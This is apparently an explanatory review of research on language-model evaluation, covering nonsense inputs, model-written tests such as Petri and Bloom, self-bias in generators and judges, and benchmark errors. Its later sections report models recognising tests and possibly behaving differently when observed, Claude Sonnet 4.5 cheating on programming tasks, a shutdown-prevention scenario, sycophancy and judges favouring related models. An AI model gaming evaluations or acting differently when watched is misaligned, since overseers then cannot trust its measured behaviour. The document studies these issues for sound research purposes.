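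The samples also seem to be very small, since all of GPT-4o mini's in-domain scores on this task are multiples of one eighth. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o speculative, and they tested no reasoning models. Their experiment with OLMo shows that training can tie answers to sentence patterns, but they have much weaker evidence that this happens in the chatbots people use.

### Following the rules of an invented language

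Researchers can also give a model new rules that contradict the patterns in its training text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test the view that language models only reuse superficial statistics, such as which words tend to occur together. The researchers described invented languages to several models, including GPT-4o, without giving examples of the output they wanted.

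Their clearest experiment uses pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt asks for an ordinary story. A second lists the rare pairs but still asks for an ordinary English story. A third presents the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in 50 stories.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Pairs listed | Pairs to be used |
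|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

The models' writing changed slightly when the prompt showed them the pairs and greatly when it told them to use the pairs. Simple echoing of the prompt can't explain this difference. A Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions did not reliably distinguish between the two prompts.

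The test is easy to pass, because a string of rare pairs in random order would score 100%. It shows that the models followed the instruction, but not that their stories meant anything. Translation into an invented language is a stricter test because it has an answer key. Some models produced exact matches, even in a version where the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

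These results are good evidence against the narrow view that Zimmerman and colleagues tested. They don't show that models do something other than match patterns. The researchers accept that almost everything in their study counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas likewise describe pattern matching as an ingredient of real intelligence, not an alternative to it.

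### Clues in the letters of a word

Lupyan and Yang chose nonce words that look like English but resemble few or no existing words, so the models had to rely on context. People can also get a hint of meaning from a word's letters. Several English words for shining, such as "glitter" and "glow", begin with "gl", and a nonce word with the same beginning may suggest a similar meaning.

In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models share such intuitions. They used two experiments in Italian, each with 50 questions and 60 human participants. In the first, people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning. In the second, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones.

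When both options were invented, the models agreed with people's individual choices between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only Minerva, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English, was significantly above chance, and with only one of the two prompts. FastText, an older program that builds a word's meaning from all its overlapping groups of letters, agreed with people 66.3% of the time.

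That is close to the best possible score, because people often disagreed with one another. Chen and colleagues measured disagreement on each question as entropy, where p is the share of people who chose one of the options:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly. The average was 0.867, which corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29. Even a program that always chose the majority answer would therefore match at most about 71% of individual choices.

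FastText had an advantage, however, because it was used to select the words so that one option in each question was clearly closer to the target by its measure. This guaranteed that the questions contained the clues fastText uses, but they may not have contained other clues that a language model might share with people. The language models were also inconsistent. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o and o4-mini each gave the same answer in all three runs for only 32% of the questions in the first experiment, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing between two options.

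When the options were real words, several models did better, scoring 55% to 60%, about the same as fastText's 58.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that splitting words into tokens hides useful letter groups. GPT-4o receives the invented word "mesetta" as "mes" and "etta", preserving a real Italian ending, but it receives "silargloipe" as four fragments with no recognisable meaning. The models date from 2025 or earlier and most were trained mainly on English, so newer ones might do better.

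*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in a newer model. English speakers say "the sleeping child" but avoid "the asleep child", and they also avoid putting other adjectives of this type, such as "afloat", before a noun. In a forced choice, GPT-5.4 put familiar adjectives of this type before the noun 22.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for other adjectives. With invented adjectives, the figures were 75.0% and 65.0%, so the model didn't extend the restriction to new words. It may not have recognised from their form that they were of the restricted type. Yet models in the same study could work out a nonce word's meaning from the text before it.

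### Odd sentences and pure nonsense

A sentence made of familiar words can also seem meaningless. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) distinguishes anomalous sentences, which make sense in a suitable context, from pure nonsense, which doesn't make sense in any. "The building bounced through the party" is anomalous, because it could describe someone dressed as a building at a costume party, while "Settling dog transparent" is pure nonsense.

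Olsen and Padó took 200 sentences from five datasets of impossible or unacceptable sentences. For each sentence, two small models, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B (2024), wrote a context in which it might make sense. People then rated the sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), first without a context and then with one.

Even without a context, the average rating was about 3.9, and the raters used all seven scores almost equally often. With a context, the average rose to 5.3 or 5.4, depending on which model wrote the context. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 on its own, but a 6 after Llama described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run. Neither model could write a context that made sense of "The posterity conducts the origin."

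The boundary between anomaly and nonsense is less clear than these averages suggest. Two people rating the same sentence agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.16. Raters may also feel they ought to give a higher score after reading an explanation. Some explanations would work for almost any sentence, such as a fairy tale in which objects can talk. Olsen and Padó checked for this and found that the most common type of context was a setting specific to the sentence, ahead of fantasy.

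Some of the contexts Llama generated were false. For example, it described "Small bush wins no more" as a poker expression, but Olsen and Padó found no trace of it online. Inventing a fact about English like this can mislead people, even though inventing a setting is harmless when someone has asked for one.

The models also rated the sentences much lower than people did when the sentences appeared without context. Llama gave most of them a 1, and Phi's most common score was 2. The same models could write convincing contexts for many of these sentences, so their judgments depended heavily on the task in the prompt.

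### Confident answers to fragments

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, turned sensible questions into nonsense by deleting words one at a time. Their method, input reduction, removes the word that matters least to the system's answer and repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same. The importance of a word is the confidence that the system loses without it:

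g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here x is the question, x₋ᵢ is the question without word i, and f is the probability that the system gives to its original answer y. In one example, the paragraph describes where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, trained before the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without "Broncos", a reader can't tell which team the question is about. Yet deleting the word raised the system's confidence in where the answer begins from 0.90 to 0.92, so the word's importance was 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02.

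In another case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The system still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions from the reading benchmark SQuAD shrank to 2.3 words. People's F1 score fell from 80.6 on the full questions to 31.7 on the fragments.

Feng and colleagues conclude that such systems are overconfident because they are never trained to be unsure about nonsense. They then trained the reading system to be uncertain about the fragments. Its accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, and the fragments grew to an average of 5.0 words, keeping more of each question's meaning.

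The method keeps only deletions that preserve the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how the systems would respond to fragments in general. The reading system also had to choose an answer from the paragraph. A modern chatbot can reply that "did" isn't a question, so the result may not hold for chatbots.

Selection matters even more when a program searches for nonsense with a particular effect. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) showed that automatic search can find gibberish that makes a model produce a chosen ordinary sentence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. Small changes to the gibberish usually destroyed the effect. Like the word strings that Jia and Liang found by search, these inputs are rare exceptions and reveal little about how a model handles unoptimised nonsense.

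### What should a model do with nonsense?

Someone who sends "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may have had trouble with voice dictation and might welcome a guess at what they meant, or they may be testing whether the model notices that the sentence has no meaning. Guessing and saying that the sentence makes no sense are both reasonable replies, so a tester can't tell from the sentence alone which one is a failure.

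Whether a model should guess depends on the instruction. Lupyan and Yang told their models that a meaningful text lay behind the nonsense and asked for a specific translation, so a model that invented a plausible football team was doing what they had asked, and one that refused to guess would have failed. Inventing details would be dangerous if a lawyer asked a model to restore a damaged contract, and the instruction should then be to mark every uncertain word. Gemini 2.5 Pro did some of this in its translation of the passage on federal law, where it wrote "[a State]" instead of guessing which one.

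Shaib and colleagues gave no such explanation with their antonym and disfluent prompts, and their scoring treats answering with the stored fact as a sign of a problem. But a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" may have ignored the odd word or assumed that the user meant "located", just as a model may take the edit in an altered riddle for a misprint. The tester could reduce this ambiguity by telling the model that some of the questions are meaningless and that it should point these out. A model that still answered "France" would then have failed to follow a clear instruction.

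A tester can learn more by giving a model the same nonsense with different instructions. The tester could ask for the most likely original in one prompt and whether the text has a recoverable meaning in another. A model that can follow both instructions can control how it uses grammar. If it produces a confident translation whichever instruction it gets, it probably either cannot tell a good guess from a bad one or does not report the difference.

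Answering the second question requires some texts for which the right answer is "no". Researchers could make them by replacing the content words in grammatical but senseless sentences, like those of Arps and colleagues, with nonce words. The resulting passages would look just like other Jabberwocky text but have no sensible original. If a model translated them as fluently and confidently as passages that do have one, its fluency would not show whether it had recovered a meaning or made one up.

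## Tests written by language models

A language model can write thousands of test items from a short description, faster than experts can edit questions by hand. It can also write whole conversations, because it isn't limited to filling marked slots in a template. Researchers use these items mainly to find out how a model behaves, for example whether it flatters or deceives its users.

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) made the method widely known with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had language models write 154 datasets, many of them yes-or-no questions with a label for the answer that would show the behaviour being tested. Paid workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. One of the behaviours was sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat users' opinions back to them, which was stronger in the larger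 models of 2022. The ratings are good evidence that the individual questions made sense, but they can't show that a dataset covers a behaviour well, because a rater who judges one question at a time can't see what is missing.

### From a description to a score

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. The tester describes the behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief to please them.
2. A language model, the generator, writes many items that might bring the behaviour out. It can also alter existing seed items, as GPT-4o did when it paraphrased the questions in Brittlebench.
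3. Another model removes items that are unclear, repetitive or beside the point.
4. The tester reads a sample and goes back to an earlier step if many items are bad.
5. The target model, the one under test, responds to the remaining items.
6. A program compares the responses with the labels. If the responses are free text, a further model, the judge, scores them against written criteria, and the tester checks some of the scores.

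If the same model writes the questions, checks them and grades the answers, a single weakness can affect all three steps. Only a person reading the test is then likely to notice it.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released two tools for such tests in 2025. *Petri* (2025) describes the first, which is for exploration. The tester writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation rather than a finished question. In one example, a hospital patient believes that a doctor is poisoning them through a drip. A language model called the auditor plays the patient. It also writes the background instructions for the model being tested and makes up the results of any tools that model uses. The auditor can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user.

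Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor for every instruction and as judge of every conversation, so each target had 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other models, because many of the situations give a model no chance to show a particular behaviour.

The second tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one behaviour in depth, in four stages. A model first analyses the tester's description of the behaviour and any example conversations. It then invents scenarios, an auditor acts them out with the target, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

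To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models hidden instructions to show ten odd habits, one at a time. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong habit, but a hidden instruction probably produces a more obvious habit than training does by accident.

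Bloom can't replace controlled edits. Gupta and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee that two items differ by exactly one word, and that its judge may be unable to tell whether a solution to a difficult math problem is right.

Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI company controls it. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* combines Petri with Bloom, which turns a description of a behaviour into seed instructions for Petri's auditor to carry out.

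### Varying a known failure on purpose

A generator can also start from a failure that a tester has already found. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes a system that does this in four ways. In one example, a program had to name the actor who played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future* and co-hosted a certain awards ceremony. The program answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". The system recorded the failure as giving the wrong form of a name and wrote four new questions.

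| Kind | What the new question asks for | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure | The full biographical name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black* | Willard Carroll Smith II |
| Similar case without it | The professional name of an awards host born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg |
| Boundary case | The name that Michael Andrew Fox uses professionally | Michael J. Fox |
| Added stress | The full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday", with articles about other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

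The same scheme would suit the problem about undersized kiwis. A tester could repeat the failure with new irrelevant numbers, then stress the model with several irrelevant statements at once. But a model could pass both tests by ignoring every number that comes after "but". That model would fail a similar-looking problem in which five kiwis were rotten and Oliver threw them away, because the right answer would be 185. For a boundary case, the tester could keep the small kiwis in the problem and ask how many kiwis Oliver can sell to a shop that refuses small ones.

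A second model with access to the same tools checked each new item. On four benchmarks, it accepted between 73% and 98% of the items. It rejected 25 outright, and 16 of those no longer matched the intended failure or kind of variation. Checks therefore need to cover whether an item tests what was intended as well as whether it is correct.

The Fox example also shows how a generator can turn one dubious question into several. The original question, as Yuan and Qian give it, doesn't ask for a full name, so "Michael J. Fox" was a reasonable answer. The new questions do specify which name to give, but they are aimed at a weakness that the program may not have had. Yuan and Qian used the items to improve prompts and train models, not to test them, so it is still unknown how well the four kinds work as a test.

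### Tests that favour their author

A model may find its own questions easier than other models do. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this advantage for seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Because some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. The self-bias B compares this ratio on the model's own test with the ratio on a human-written benchmark:

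B = R_own − R_human

Suppose a model scores 66% on the human-written benchmark and 72% on its own test, and the reference models average 60% on both. The ratios are 1.10 and 1.20, so B is 0.10.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 on questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most of it came from errors in the answer key, which a model tends to repeat when it takes its own test. Familiar wording mattered much less. When a model rewrote human questions in its own style, its advantage was 0.021 in mathematics and 0.006 on the other questions. A model's choice of questions gave it a similarly small advantage.

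Contamination complicates the comparison. If a model has seen the human-written benchmark in training, its score on it is too high, so the model will seem to do badly on every generated test by comparison. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in some of their models.

They also combined questions from several generators, which lowered the self-bias in mathematics to 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Much of this reduction is dilution, because each model wrote only a third or a seventh of the questions, but combining generators is still an easy and sensible precaution.

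Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found a more serious effect in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 short texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated all the texts into English, and the model that had written a text also graded the translations. The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is best. (The ranks average less than 2, apparently because tied translations share the better rank.)

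| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first in its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank in its own test minus its average rank in the other two models' tests. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. Claude came last in the other two tests, so someone using only Claude's test would have drawn the opposite conclusion about it from someone using either of the others.

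To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it, Xu and colleagues had an independent translation-scoring program grade the same kind of test. With this grader, the self-bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage therefore came from the texts it wrote, and most of Claude's came from the grades it gave.

The models wrote these texts in languages they handle poorly. When they wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended questions like those people ask chatbots, and describe self-bias in English as near zero. It was near zero for Gemini and Claude but −0.21 for GPT-4.1, about the same as its self-bias in Bemba. GPT-4.1 also ranked the other two models higher than other graders did, so part of its apparent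 self-preference may be a tendency to award ties.

### Less variety and easier questions

Xu and colleagues' prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts on different topics still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. All three models used a narrower vocabulary than human writers in the same languages, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same phrases. Gemini also translated such repetitive texts better than the other two models did, which gave it an advantage on the test made from its own texts. When Xu and colleagues kept only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts, self-bias was clearly smaller than with the 50 least varied, and for Claude it disappeared.

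A test can also be poor even when each item is sound. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions often met the guidelines for the originals and cost far less to produce, but they were easier for other models. This may be because a model that tends to overlook a certain kind of negation seldom writes questions that depend on it, or because the model tends to write simple questions in general.

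The choice of generator affects what a test covers. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for Bloom, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions that leaned towards the Democrats. The choice of auditor also affects the results. One of the planted habits was to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. With most auditors, the altered model scored about 6 points higher on this habit than the ordinary one. With GPT-5 as auditor, the difference was only 1 point, so a tester who used only GPT-5 could easily have concluded that the habit was hardly there.

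A large test set can contain few distinct ideas. At one of Bloom's settings, for example, 50 conversations consist of ten scenarios and four altered versions of each. As with template variants, the altered versions add much less information than new scenarios would. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic situations but good at varying ones that people supplied, which is why Petri relies on people for its seed instructions.

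### Graders that favour their relatives

Xu and colleagues tested grading separately by having the three models grade translations of texts that people had written. Self-bias in translations into English was −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT-4.1 and −0.30 for Claude. Xu and colleagues argue that bias in writing and bias in grading reinforce each other. Claude's results fit this, but GPT-4.1 showed less self-bias when it both wrote the texts and graded (−0.29) than when it only graded.

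A judge can also favour models from the same company. In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, GPT-5 gave itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini better ratings for behaviour than the other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models largely matched theirs. Anthropic calls this slight evidence of bias. The pattern is more specific than general leniency, which would have improved the ratings of all the targets.

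The effect can be far larger when the criteria are vague, as they were when Llama 2 70B graded its own texts in Skill-Mix in 2023.

Someone has to grade by hand to find out which judges are right, because comparing judges with one another shows only that they disagree. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations themselves and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so part of the models' lead over the other judges comes from tuning. With only 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92.

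Some disagreement between judges is also due to chance. Anthropic found that when the same judge scored Petri conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. Two different judges are unlikely to agree more closely.

### Do generated tests rank models as human-written ones do?

A biased test can still rank models correctly. *EvalBuilder* (2026) measures this by the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order. Five models form ten pairs, so if the tests put eight of them in the same order, the measure is 80%. Kendall's τ, a common rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in different orders, or 0.6 here.

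Several studies found good agreement between model-written tests and existing benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues found that models' scores on generated and human-written tests had an average correlation of 0.66 with a single generator and 0.83 with their full method, which combines generators and corrects some of their errors. In *League of LLMs* (2025), models evaluated one another without a fixed set of questions. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.74 with established mathematics rankings, and at 0.81 and 0.93 with two programming benchmarks. According to *SHELF* (2026), Majurski and Matuszek showed that generated tests can reproduce human-made rankings if the generator works from real documents.

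*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that models' results on a set of synthetic proofs had a correlation of 0.89 with their results on a set of expert-graded proofs. The models did slightly better on the synthetic proofs, which fits Gill and colleagues' finding that generated items tend to be easier.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares five models in systems that look up documents before answering. The rankings from generated and human-written questions differed substantially. Some combinations of dataset and measure gave a negative τ, which means that the two sets of questions put more than half of the pairs of models in opposite orders.

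The results are easier to reconcile when we consider how far apart the models are in ability. Almost any reasonable test will rank a very strong model above a very weak one, and a few such pairs can raise a correlation considerably. Among five similar models, small biases and chance can change the order. Xu and colleagues found that their three leading models ranked three weaker open-weight models in the same order, but each ranked itself first among the leaders. A generated test is therefore reasonable for telling strong models from weak ones, but a model should not write and grade the test that decides between it and a close rival.

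### When a model recognises the test

Generated conversations often contain clues that they are artificial. Anthropic compared messages written by Petri's auditor with real messages to chatbots. The auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and "genuine" 183 times as often, and it asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. In one scenario, the messages had dates from 2024, which a model trained on later text could use to detect that the situation wasn't real. Many altered questions are just as conspicuous, because users rarely ask chatbots about invented things such as tolmets.

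A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can distort results in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects somebody to check, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The simplest way to measure recognition is to count how often a model writes that it is probably in a test. Among 16 models that Gupta and colleagues tested with Bloom, only Grok 4 and three Claude models from 2025 did so repeatedly. Training can make this more frequent. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one model's training. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was in an evaluation, according to OpenAI's report on its safety tests (the system card), which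 Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

Such counts miss any model that recognises a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore examined the internal activity of six models. A simple classifier trained on that activity could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six, with a score above 0.7 at the best stage of the calculation. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random test prompt above a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. But the classifier could be relying on differences in topic and style between the two kinds of prompt. The result also doesn't show whether the models use the information that the classifier detects.

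Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead showed a judge a Petri transcript next to a real transcript of someone using Claude for programming, and asked which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the Petri transcript for the real one. It would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

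The win rate was 4.6% with Petri's ordinary settings and rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy from real background instructions, tool descriptions and program code. Meridian Labs' add-on Dish goes further by running the target inside its real software. Meridian Labs says this gives the target the same instructions and tools it would have in actual use, so the auditor has less to invent.

Using real materials doesn't help much if the situation itself is implausible. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to that version raised it only to 19.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled even genuine conversations as tests, and it was most suspicious of harmful requests.

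Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made test scenarios more realistic by rewriting the seed instructions and adding a model that reads each of the auditor's messages and sends back implausible ones before the target gets them. Claude models then mentioned a test less often, with a median reduction of 47.3%. However, several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Transcripts suggested that some models missed the opportunity for misconduct because the new scenarios surrounded it with routine material. A tester who saw only the scores might have thought that the models behaved better when they believed the situation was real.

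Researchers have found less evidence than one might expect that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

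Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. It cheated about as often in the more realistic versions as in the ordinary ones. But they ran only 50 conversations per version, so if the model cheated about half the time, they could have missed a change of up to 20 percentage points. The judge still picked out the realistic versions as tests in about two thirds of the comparisons, so the model may have recognised both kinds.

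## Faulty test items and mistaken conclusions

A wrong answer key causes correct replies to be marked wrong. Suppose a model answers 95% of sound questions correctly, and 6% of the altered questions in a test have an unusable key. The model can earn marks only on the other 94%, so it scores 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%. It appears to do 5.7 points worse than on clean seed items, though its ability hasn't changed.

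The apparent loss is the model's true accuracy times the share of items with wrong answer keys, so it is largest for the most accurate models. A model with 50% accuracy would lose only 3 points on the same test. Scores that require several right answers at once fall more. On contrast sets of four questions, if errors are independent, the stronger model's consistency would fall from 81% to 64%.

Faulty items also make up a far larger share of a model's failures than of the test. If 60 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key and the model gets 95% of the other 940 right, the key causes 60 errors and the model causes 47. If the model were right 99% of the time, the key would still cause 60 errors and the model only about 9, so most of the failures a tester read would be faulty questions. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) reports this pattern in tests of writing code for computer chips. Roughly 5% to 10%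 of the tasks were ambiguous, but a large fraction of the tasks that models always failed had a flaw.

### Synonyms that change the meaning

A program that searches for edits that make a model fail collects faulty items even faster, because changing a text's meaning is an easy way to change the model's answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two such programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier's output changes. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output switched from favourable to unfavourable, and most readers would probably also judge the edited review unfavourable.

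Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

They then made TextFooler stricter about meaning and grammar. Its success rate against the classifiers of the time fell from 85–95% of texts, depending on the dataset, to 5–15%. The stricter rules must also have blocked some sound edits, so not all of the lost successes were faulty. When they dropped only the rule on how close in meaning a replacement word had to be, the rate rose to between 53% and 87%, while dropping the grammar check hardly changed it. Most of the classifiers' apparent weakness therefore depended on loose synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really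 Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) adds that the grammar checker misses wrong verb forms, so even the texts produced under the stricter rules contain errors.

### How often test items are wrong

Model-written questions are not necessarily worse than human-written ones. For *BenchBench* (2026), two people checked 146 of 16,669 model-written items, and at least one found a fatal flaw in 5 (3.4%). With so small a sample, the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 8%. The two agreed on only one of the five, so even people who look for faults can easily miss them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports wrong answer keys in 3% of a sample of generated machine-learning problems and in none of the finance problems that an expert checked.

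Human-written benchmarks have comparable error rates. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid. After correction, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest among the models compared. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts, which raised the scores of eight leading models by 7 to 10 points on average.

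Translation is riskier. A question about the number of letters in a word, for example, can have a different answer in another language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of the items it sampled from a machine-translated Icelandic version of MMLU were valid. Icelandic questions that a model wrote and people corrected were much better. An audit of Arabic benchmarks for *Jais 3* (2026) removed 5.3% of 69,168 items, and the share removed ranged from 0.6% of one benchmark to 18.2% of another. About half of the removed items had a wrong answer key. The audit could not detect faults in items where every model's answer matched the key, so the true share of faulty items is probably higher.

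An error in a seed item is especially damaging because a generator copies it into every variant. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in benchmarks built from those datasets, sometimes repeated across many generated variants.

### Apple's puzzles

A puzzle generator can produce faulty items even when its grading program is perfect. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that become harder as a single number, N, increases.

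| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move between three pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Checkers of each colour that have to swap sides | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Pairs of an actor and an agent who have to cross in a small boat | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks to restack in a given order | Roughly proportional to N |

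A simulator checked every move, and the whole solution counted as wrong if one move was illegal. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 attempts at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and kept only replies in the requested format. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning.

On small puzzles, the models did as well or better without reasoning. Reasoning helped on medium ones, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

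### The objections and Apple's reply

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for two people with up to three pairs, and a boat for three with more pairs. With a boat that holds k people, where k is 2 or 3, N pairs can cross only if N ≤ 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take five pairs across but not six, so no list of moves could pass any puzzle with six or more pairs.

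Lawsen (2025) pointed this out within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen adds that models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example.

Lawsen also objected that some solutions are too long for the models' token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for N disks needs 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens. That is 40,950 for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13, so a 64,000-token limit rules out 13. The first version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves at every stage of their reasoning. The correction weakens the objection, because most models had failed before nine disks. Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

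Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits running too few trials. But the program is a textbook exercise, and a model can write it without being able to work through 32,767 moves one by one.

A smaller objection is that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, although the simulator also accepted longer ones. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one of any length. Apple's revised paper omits the word "minimum" from the prompt.

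In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. They also showed that the first illegal move comes early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. I find this a convincing answer to the objection about length, because an output limit would leave the list of moves unfinished but would not explain an illegal move near the start.

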